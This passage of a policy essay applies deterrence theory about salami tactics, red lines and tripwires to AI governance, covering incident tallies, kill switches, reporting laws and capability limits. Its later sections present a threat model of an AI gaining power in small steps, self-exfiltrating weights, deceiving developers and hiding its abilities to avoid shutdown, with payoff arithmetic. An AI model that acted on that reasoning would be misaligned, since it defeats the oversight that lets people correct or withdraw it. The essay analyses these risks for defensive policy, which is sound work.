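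Maass thinks states should use formal alliances and plain diplomacy to send signals about the next step, since the general ban on conquest did not stop Iraq in 1990 or Russia in 2014. But signals alone cannot stop an expander that wants the present slice for its own sake, as the last row of the table shows.

In the example, only denial works without requiring the defender to retaliate. This is Maass's main reason for preferring denial to threats of later military retaliation, which leave the defender to decide whether to start a war.

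### Sharp and vague red lines

A red line is a declared limit that an opponent risks punishment for crossing. A sharp line deters because both sides will know if it is crossed, and because the government that drew it has staked its reputation on responding. But the opponent also learns from it how far it can go. In May 2024, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines said that if a willful act killed a Filipino, it would come very close to an act of war. Less than three weeks later, Chinese coast guard crews carrying knives and axes boarded Philippine navy boats at Second Thomas Shoal. A sailor lost a thumb but nobody died, and the Philippine government declined to call the clash an armed attack. The violence fell just short of Marcos's line, though China may not have planned it with his words in mind.

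The choice of red line also determines how a rival can still advance. Altman and Miller examine this problem in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A government can forbid a rival to enrich uranium, build a weapon or test one, but each of these lines has weaknesses that let the rival advance while limiting its punishment. If a country knows it will be attacked only for testing a weapon, it can make every preparation short of a test.

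Vague red lines encourage adversaries to probe them. In the 1950s the United States deliberately left unclear whether it would defend Quemoy, a small island that the Chinese Nationalist government held just off the Communist-ruled mainland. American forces might respond if an attack there seemed to be the prelude to one on Taiwan. China shelled the island heavily in 1954 and again in 1958. Schelling thought China enjoyed being able to stir up a crisis there at will and keep it under control.

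Governments can define the forbidden act precisely while leaving the response vague. The North Atlantic Treaty, for instance, treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but lets each member choose its response. This flexibility reduces the risk that a government will have to carry out an excessive threat, though the commitment does not cover acts short of an armed attack.

A threat must also come with a promise not to carry it out if the other side complies. Schelling explains that "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other side believes that stopping will keep it safe. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don’t*, an article in *International Security*, argues that even severe and believable threats can fail without this assurance. An expanding state that expects sanctions to continue whatever it does has no reason to stop.

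### When nobody enforces the line

In *When Redlines Fail*, published three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Altman and Powers (2022) warned that an adversary can ignore a red line, though they did not think governments should stop drawing them. If an adversary does ignore one, the government that drew it must carry out its threat or visibly fail to. Schelling worried about visible failure because commitments depend on one another. The United States had to react in one place so that the Soviet Union would expect it to react in the next.

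A state that fails to enforce a red line can still gain something from having drawn it, as the United States did in Syria. President Obama warned in August 2012 that using chemical weapons would change his calculations about the war there. A year later, Syrian forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus. Obama threatened air strikes but did not carry them out. Soon after the threat, Russia and the United States agreed on a plan under which Syria gave up about 1,300 tons of declared chemical weapons. The plan only partly worked. The Syrian government used sarin again in April 2017, and this time the United States fired missiles at the airbase involved.

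It is hard to tell how much an unenforced red line weakens a government's other threats. Snyder and Borghard found little sign that leaders suffer for it at home, but foreign opponents may still draw conclusions. Colas noted in mid-2022 that Ukraine's supporters had crossed many of the red lines Russians had announced since February, and inferred that Russia lacked the ability or the will to stop them. Those governments later sent rocket artillery, then tanks, then fighter jets, which was itself a kind of salami tactic. Yet they still feared to send their own armies to fight, and did not do so in those years. Russia's failure to defend its other lines therefore gave them little evidence of how it would respond if they did.

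### Natural stopping points

Some lines are easier to defend than others of equal value because a retreating defender has no obvious place to stop beyond them. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines a negotiator who has demanded 60 percent of something and retreats to 50. The negotiator can plausibly stop there, but at 49 percent the other side will assume that the retreat will continue. Similarly, everyone expects troops who fall back to a river to make a stand there, and has no reason to expect one at any particular point beyond it.

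Schelling uses the same idea to explain why armies did not use poison gas on the battlefields of the Second World War. Allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, whereas "no gas" needed no negotiation. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a set of extracts from *Arms and Influence*, includes the same argument about nuclear weapons, that if ten are acceptable, it is hard to say why eleven are not.

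A clear line between permitted and forbidden acts is useful against salami tactics because an expander benefits when every step differs from the last only in degree. A rule against any construction on a reef, for example, is easier to enforce than a limit on the size of buildings. But the clearest line may forbid harmless acts or let the expander take something valuable.

Stopping points also matter in choosing a response, and Schelling and Maass disagree about whether to retaliate in kind. Schelling prefers to, for example by canceling one cultural visit in return for another, because the opponent can then see what the punishment is for and where it will end. Maass favors retaliating against unconnected interests when the defender would lose less by doing so. Colas calls this "broadening the quarrel" and gives the speculative example of cutting visas for Chinese students in response to expansion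 in the South China Sea. Broadening is attractive when the defender has no easy way to respond where the provocation occurred. But a government that does it should say which act it is punishing and what would end the punishment, since the opponent cannot infer either from a visa rule.

### Tripwires

A tripwire is a small force that cannot stop an attack but makes it hard for the defender to stay out of the fighting that follows. Schelling asks what the 7,000 American troops in Berlin's Western garrison could do and answers, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would have put so much American pride and reputation at stake that the United States could not have let the matter end there.

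In Maass's terms, a tripwire makes the slice larger for the defender. If the expander in the example had to kill a garrison that the defender valued at 3, the defender would lose 5 instead of 2. Retaliating would then save the defender 0.4 × (5 + 3) = 3.2 on average, more than the 3 it would lose by retaliating.

Altman thinks tripwires are often the best tool against faits accomplis, and he sees Japan's lack of one on the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, as a serious weakness. But placing troops on a disputed island can itself be a provocation and a fait accompli. Altman thinks Japan's opportunity to place troops there gradually is closing as China grows stronger. He also doubts that allied tripwires will always be enough, or that American ones will always be worth the risk.

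Tripwires can also give a junior partner control over its protector. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, moved many of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, from which they could hardly have withdrawn under fire. This made it hard for the United States to abandon the island, though it might have preferred not to defend it.

### NATO's battalions

In July 2016, NATO decided to station a multinational battalion in each of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. The troops arrived during 2017, about 4,500 in all, under British, Canadian, German and American command. Maass cites the decision as a way to increase in advance what an aggressor stands to lose, particularly if the troops add to local defenses as well as serving as a tripwire.

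At first, NATO's battalions were closer to a tripwire. In June 2022, Estonia's prime minister, Kaja Kallas, complained that under NATO's plans Russia would overrun her country before the alliance liberated it 180 days later. That month, NATO leaders agreed to enlarge the battalions to brigades where necessary, which moved the policy toward denial.

Russia did not seize territory from any of the four countries in the years that followed, although it invaded Ukraine, which had no such protection. But smaller intrusions continued. In May 2024, Russian border guards removed 24 buoys that Estonia had placed in the Narva River to mark the shipping channel along the border. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Nine days later, three Russian fighter jets spent about 12 minutes over Estonian waters. The battalions were never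 likely to prevent such acts, because Russia could carry them out without fighting the soldiers stationed there.

### Philippine publicity

The Philippines has its own tripwire at Second Thomas Shoal, where it deliberately grounded an old warship, the *Sierra Madre*, in 1999 and has kept a few marines aboard ever since. China has put pressure on the garrison by trying to block its supply boats instead of storming the ship. Schelling explains that a blockade does little harm on the first day and not much more on the second, so there is no obvious moment to respond.

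In early 2023 the Philippine coast guard began to publicize incidents with Chinese ships systematically. That February it released footage of a Chinese ship shining a laser at a Philippine crew. It also took journalists on patrols. Publicity makes it harder for China to deny a step and builds a public record of earlier ones. It may also persuade foreign governments to help, which would make it easier for the Philippines to respond.

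Chinese pressure increased at first, with water-cannon attacks and collisions becoming more serious over the next year and a half, up to the clash in June 2024. The following month, the two governments reached a provisional arrangement for supply missions, and later missions passed without comparable violence. The Philippines kept its outpost and gained support from the United States and Japan. At Scarborough Shoal, where the Philippines had no outpost, China kept control and strengthened its claim.

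An injured sailor, a risk of American involvement and direct talks all came at about the same time, so the arrangement shouldn't be credited to publicity. The difference between the shoals suggests that occupation mattered more than publicity. Publicity can also make compromise harder, since both governments must explain any concession to an angry public.

### Defending forward in cyberspace

The US Defense Department adopted "defend forward" in its 2018 cyber strategy. The policy is to disrupt hostile cyber activity at its source, including activity well below the level of armed conflict. US Cyber Command carries it out through a doctrine called persistent engagement.

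US Cyber Command reportedly cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran political influence campaigns, around the day of the 2018 midterm elections. In 2020 it disrupted TrickBot, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread ransomware, but TrickBot's operators rebuilt much of it. Cyber Command also sends teams to search partner countries' networks when invited, and one team worked in Ukraine in the months before the 2022 invasion. Finding an intruder's tools abroad lets defenders elsewhere block them, so the intruder must put more work into its next attempt.

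These operations did not prevent some of the most serious intrusions of the period. In December 2020 a private security company discovered that Russian intelligence had entered several US government agencies through SolarWinds software. In 2024 American agencies reported that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, so it was already inside when defending forward was new. The public record supports the claim that the policy can interrupt particular operations. It doesn't show that rivals now make fewer gains overall, though the most successful American operations may still be secret.

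### What would count as success

A defender succeeds if the expander takes fewer slices, keeps them for less time, loses more in taking each one or settles for less valuable ones. Success is hardest to judge when the expander does not advance, because it may never have wanted to.

Suppose a government thinks a new deployment has an even chance of working, and that a working deployment would stop every attempt while a useless one would stop none. If the opponent had only a 30 percent chance of trying something within five years, five quiet years would raise the government's confidence from 50 to 59 percent. If the opponent had an 80 percent chance of trying, they would raise it to 83 percent. A quiet period is therefore strong evidence of deterrence only where there was good reason to expect an attempt.

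This makes NATO's deployment difficult to judge. Russia had not seized land from these members before the battalions arrived, and the alliance's general promise may have been enough to deter it. The South China Sea and computer networks offer more evidence because opponents kept trying there. Analysts can compare protected places with unprotected ones, or see whether an expander changes its methods after a new measure. A change of methods shows that the measure had an effect, but total losses may stay the same if the new method works equally well.

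### What it costs to answer small steps

A state that responds to small steps will also respond to many innocent ones. Suppose 1 percent of 1,000 incidents belong to a hostile campaign, and investigators correctly flag 90 percent of those but also flag 5 percent of the rest. They will flag about 59 incidents, only nine of them hostile. Treating all 59 as aggression would waste effort and could create the rivalry that the defender fears.

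Small disputes can also put large forces at risk. In August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were supervising the trimming of a poplar tree in the Korean demilitarized zone. Three days later, the United States sent engineers to cut the tree down, backed by infantry, helicopters and bombers. North Korea did not interfere, and its leader expressed regret. The response had a clear stopping point, since the engineers left once the tree was down, but a nervous soldier on either side could have started a much larger fight. Such displays would also become less effective if states used them often. Schelling warns that Congress would "cheapen the currency" if it passed a solemn resolution for every small place it wanted the Soviet Union to leave alone.

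Denial avoids some of these dangers but requires spending before anything has gone wrong. Altman warns that China could occupy outposts in the Spratlys that others had evacuated during a storm, so garrisons have to stay in place even in bad weather. Maass recognizes that expanders choose peripheral targets, which are the ones defenders least want to pay to protect.

Denial is worthwhile when it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. Suppose an unprotected island has a 5 percent chance of falling each year, and the defender would lose 2 from the island itself and 3 from later steps. Complete protection is then worth 0.05 × (2 + 3) = 0.25 a year, so a garrison that costs 1 a year is not worthwhile. If the later losses would be 25 instead, protection is worth 0.05 × (2 + 25) = 1.35 a year, and the garrison is worthwhile. The decision depends mostly on how far the defender thinks the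 expander will go, which a careful expander tries hardest to conceal.

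## Applying those counter-strategies to AI

A defender that cannot tell how far an expander will go can still track what the expander has already taken. Governments do this badly because leaders change and the news stops covering minor losses. AI developers start with better evidence because they log nearly everything their systems do, but in 2026 each company held only its own logs, and the important parts often took months to become known.

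### Adding up small steps

Suppose investigators score each incident by how much lasting power it gave an AI system, and a rule requires a forceful response to any incident that scores above 5. Ten incidents that score 2 each would never trigger a response. A rule that requires a response when the running total passes 15 would trigger one at the eighth incident, when the total reaches 16.

The second rule can fail too if people count badly. The table applies several versions of it to the same ten events.

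| How the rule counts | Highest score or total | When people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Each event alone, trigger above 5 | 2 | Never |
| Running total, trigger above 15 | 20 | At the eighth event |
| Separate totals for four companies with two or three events each | 6 | Never |
| Running total, but scores fade by 20 percent between events | 8.9 | Never |
| Running total, but the developer scores each event 1.5 | 15 | Never |

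Someone outside the companies therefore has to hold a shared record of incidents. There is a precedent in American aviation, where pilots have reported near misses since 1976 to NASA, which does not regulate them. Outsiders should also check the scores, because a developer that rates its own incidents can stay below the trigger by scoring them slightly too low. A score should fall when someone reverses the AI's gain, not just because time has passed, since a stolen password that still works is as useful after a year as it was on the first day.

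Using totals also flags innocent systems. If an ordinary system causes an average of three such incidents a year, at random, it has about a 1 percent chance of causing eight or more in a year. If the company doubles its use of the system and incidents double too, the chance rises to 26 percent, although the system behaves no worse than before. Dividing the total by the amount of use would correct for this, but it would also let a fast-growing system keep gaining power without raising its score. It would be better to respond to the first trigger by investigating whether the steps fit together, and to save harsher measures for cases where they do.

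### Responses small enough to use

In the earlier example from Maass's game, the defender stood to lose 5 in all, so giving up only 0.5 to respond would be worthwhile if the response had more than a 10 percent chance of working.

For an AI agent, the mildest response might be to remove one permission. A company could respond more strongly by requiring a person's approval for certain actions, stopping the run, limiting the system to a few customers, or withdrawing it. The company should decide in advance who may take each step, because an engineer who has to persuade an executive before stopping a run has one more reason to let it continue.

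Mild responses used alone let an expander go further before the risk outweighs the gain, as did the partial responses that companies chose in 2026. A company can reduce this problem by basing each response on the running total of incidents, so that the eighth minor incident brings a stronger response than the first, even if the two look identical.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recommend that states competing over AI clearly communicate their escalation ladders. They expect states to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening sabotage, ranging from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centers. Because the threat targets aggressive bids for dominance, it would do little to deter an AI, or a state, that advanced in steps too small to justify an attack. But they also recommend building AI infrastructure far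 from population centers, which would make force a more usable last resort against an AI too.

### Dependence and the power to withdraw

Mohseni ends the analysis of human leverage with six recommendations. One is to monitor how much AI systems still depend on people for labor, chips and power, as well as how capable the systems are. If robots took over the maintenance of a model's data centers while its abilities stayed the same, a test of those abilities would not detect the change.

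Companies have begun to publish figures relevant to part of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how the company allocates its computing power. The first measure shows how much one company's research has come to rely on AI, but it would not show whether a hospital could still work without AI or whether an AI could obtain electricity without human workers. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to its own risk staff's, and to have them report incidents. If the same evaluators also worked at other companies, they could supply the shared record.

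Mohseni also recommends preserving people's ability to impose costs on AI if bargaining fails, because they will have no other leverage once AI stops needing them. Members of Congress have shown interest in one way of doing this, a kill switch. The Framework Podcast (2026) describes the Lieu–Moran AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that came days after the Hugging Face break-in. Senator John Kennedy prepared another kill switch bill in September, but *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Congress had no timetable for voting on it.

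The legal power to switch off an AI does not ensure that the switch works. If withdrawing an AI takes five actions, such as canceling credentials and moving work to another supplier, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of success, all five will succeed only 77 percent of the time. Drills would reveal which actions fail and could shorten the recovery. Suppose a company loses $1 million for each day without its main AI system and would need 30 days to find another way to do the work, so that withdrawing the system would cost $30 million. Four one-day drills a year would cost $4 million, and if they cut the recovery time to five days, a real withdrawal would cost $5 million. Managers would also learn which tasks nobody can do any more without the AI, so they could limit further dependence where it is greatest.

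Whoever controls the computing an AI uses can decide whether to withdraw its access. Mohseni recommends considering who benefits from that control, as well as safety. A cloud company that could cut off a dangerous AI might prefer to keep it as a customer, so a public authority should also be able to order the cutoff.

### What companies and reporting laws count

In their published safety frameworks, AI companies name dangerous abilities, set thresholds for them and promise safeguards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus on requiring such frameworks. The thresholds mostly concern what a model can do in tests, so they can miss a model of modest ability that has accumulated a lot of access.

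The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines these by the harm they cause, such as a death, serious damage to property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A companion code of practice comes closer to counting an AI's gains, because it calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's control.

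California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most categories of incident involve actual harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the chance of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A campaign of small steps could therefore continue for a long time without producing a reportable incident.

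SB 53 creates a limited shared record by requiring a state office to publish an annual summary of incidents from 2027. But the summary will be anonymous, so readers may be unable to tell that several incidents involved the same model. A reporting deadline also cannot shorten the time before discovery. OpenAI may have taken 54 days to learn of the Medicare breach, and a 15-day deadline would have started only then.

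AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California law with similar ones in New York and Illinois, and defends mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also supports the approach, because acting early could entrench bad policies while waiting could leave people exposed. On this view, SB 53 should produce the evidence that later laws need. Ziosi adds that California must still ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Work on incident reporting would be a good opportunity to request reports of small incidents too, at least in a brief standard form.

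### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes it as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. In regular audits, auditors could detect a gradual accumulation of power that a single incident report would miss, if they compared AI permissions and dependence on AI with the previous year's. But because the accord is voluntary, a company can leave it when an audit becomes inconvenient.

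Two weeks earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for more. In their letter, ARI (2026) and others called for government-set safety standards and mandatory independent audits, and urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

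The three main bills before Congress in December leave stronger state laws in place. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Rule | What it acts on | Main weakness against small steps |
|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | A model's tested abilities | The company can revise its own thresholds |
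| EU and state reporting laws | Mostly serious harm from one event | Many small gains harm nobody |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and audits | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations of advanced models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | A model can gain access before release or long after it |
| SAFE AI Act | Testing before internal or public use, and the pace of development | Most measures would start after 18 months |

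The SAFE AI Act comes closest to an adequate defense against small steps. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use, the stage at which most of the 2026 incidents began. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain specified levels of human oversight. The oversight requirement could be used to limit growing dependence on AI as well as automated research.

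The bill's range of responses is less complete. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) mentions civil penalties for violations and emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. A gradual campaign may pose no immediate danger until its last step. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, models will handle tasks about 23 times as long by the end of the 18-month delay. Mohseni recommends making commitments about AI's future terms while people can still halt its development, and the same reasoning seems to apply equally to bringing the bill's main provisions forward.

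Any requirement to test models also depends on the tester's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a similar framework, points out that the requirement binds only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with each new release.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft with a much higher threshold. It limits government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. A narrow power protects companies from officials who might block models for political reasons, but requiring the risk to be imminent would make the government wait for the kind of event that salami tactics avoid.

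### Limits on how capable AI may become

A different proposal would limit the AI systems themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026).

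OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing such limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. If a model gave probability p to each piece of text that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower loss and perplexity.

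In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within the limit and shift effort to that stage.

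Companies also measure loss on their own data and in their own units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*), so outsiders can compare the shapes of two curves but not their heights. Even how a company divides text changes the result. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. A company that divides the passage into 50 pieces reports a loss of 2 per piece and a perplexity of 7.4, while one that divides it into 80 reports a loss of 1.25 and a perplexity of 3.5. A limit that applied to every company would therefore require them all to use the same test.

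A limit on capability is a partial defense against salami tactics. It would keep an AI from becoming skilled enough for some of the larger steps, but the AI could still collect permissions and trust while staying below the limit. The limit might also give capable systems a reason to hide their abilities. Mohseni therefore recommends that decisions to halt AI not depend on capability alone.

A variation on Mohseni's earlier example shows how much this could help. In the original, the AI valued continuing at 50 and showing its ability meant certain shutdown, so it would hide that ability if hiding reduced its payoff by less than 40. Now suppose regulators also consider how much access the AI has and how easily people could replace it, so that a capable AI has a 70 percent chance of continuing. Showing its ability is then worth 35, and the AI will hide it only if hiding reduces its payoff by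 less than 5.

### When defenders move their own thresholds

Developers, like an expander, can weaken a rule in small steps. If they raised a capability limit by 5 percent at a time, each change would look modest, but fifteen of them would more than double the limit. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses OpenAI's proposal as a fancy way of setting no limits. That criticism could prove right if each company judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, but it is too harsh if outsiders judge them.

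Anthropic's safety policy shows how this pressure works. In 2023 the company committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause and promised to publish regular risk reports instead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft of the revised policy, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise slowly, with no single moment raising an alarm.

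Nine months later, in an amended securities filing on November 10, Anthropic stated that it had met one of its remaining thresholds, the one for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic applied it as written, without waiting for proof. But it had already given up the promise that could have obliged it to stop unilaterally. Outsiders also had little means of judging the matter because Anthropic had redacted parts of METR's assessment.

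In a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, critics responded by calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They objected that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, The Next Web, 2026). The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had agreed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that voluntary industry pauses could not stop the race. A critic can accept Anthropic's prediction about a lone pause and still object to what the company did next.

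Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, but any developer could make the same argument at any threshold, because there will nearly always be a competitor that has not stopped. Since 2025, OpenAI's framework has let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If every developer has such a clause, the least cautious one effectively sets the standard for all.

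Developers could apply a cumulative trigger to their own rules. A company might be free to loosen a threshold by a total of 10 percent from its original value, but need an outside body's approval for anything more. If it loosened the threshold in steps of 5 percent, the second step would need approval, because the two compound to 10.25 percent. The company would also need approval to remove any promise that has no number attached, such as a commitment to pause.

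### Miscounting, interruption and competition

A running record can put the company that searches hardest for incidents at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents that score 2, and one finds 16 while the other finds four. The careful company's total is 32, which is above a trigger of 15, while the careless company's is only 8. Auditors could correct for this by planting harmless test incidents and checking how many each company finds. If the companies find 80 and 20 percent of the planted incidents, auditors can estimate that each had about 20 real ones. The estimate would be too low for kinds of incident the auditors hadn't thought to plant.

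Interrupting useful systems also harms people who did nothing wrong. In the earlier example of an innocent system in heavier use, users would lose about 1.8 days of service a year on average (0.26 × 7) if each trigger led to a week's withdrawal. They would lose about three hours a year if it led to a review that took the system offline for half a day. Hospitals and power companies would need a fallback even for the half-day outage. Without one, the shutdown could do more immediate damage than the incidents that caused it. This is a good reason to start with mild responses, but not to give up the severe ones, since a system that people dare not interrupt has already gained a great deal of power.

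Competition is harder to overcome. Suppose a company that pauses for a month loses 2 units of value in work and another 6 in customers if its rival continues, but gains 3 from the reduction in risk. A company that pauses alone ends up 5 worse off. If a common rule makes both pause, neither loses customers and each ends up at least 1 better off. Companies might support such a rule even though they wouldn't pause alone, if they trusted the regulator to apply it equally.

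Countries face the same problem without a regulator above them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and less valuable research to steal. This effect would shrink as Chinese developers relied more on their own research. The problem also arises mainly with rules that slow AI development. A country could keep a shared record of incidents, make permissions expire and practice withdrawing access while its companies kept building more capable models.
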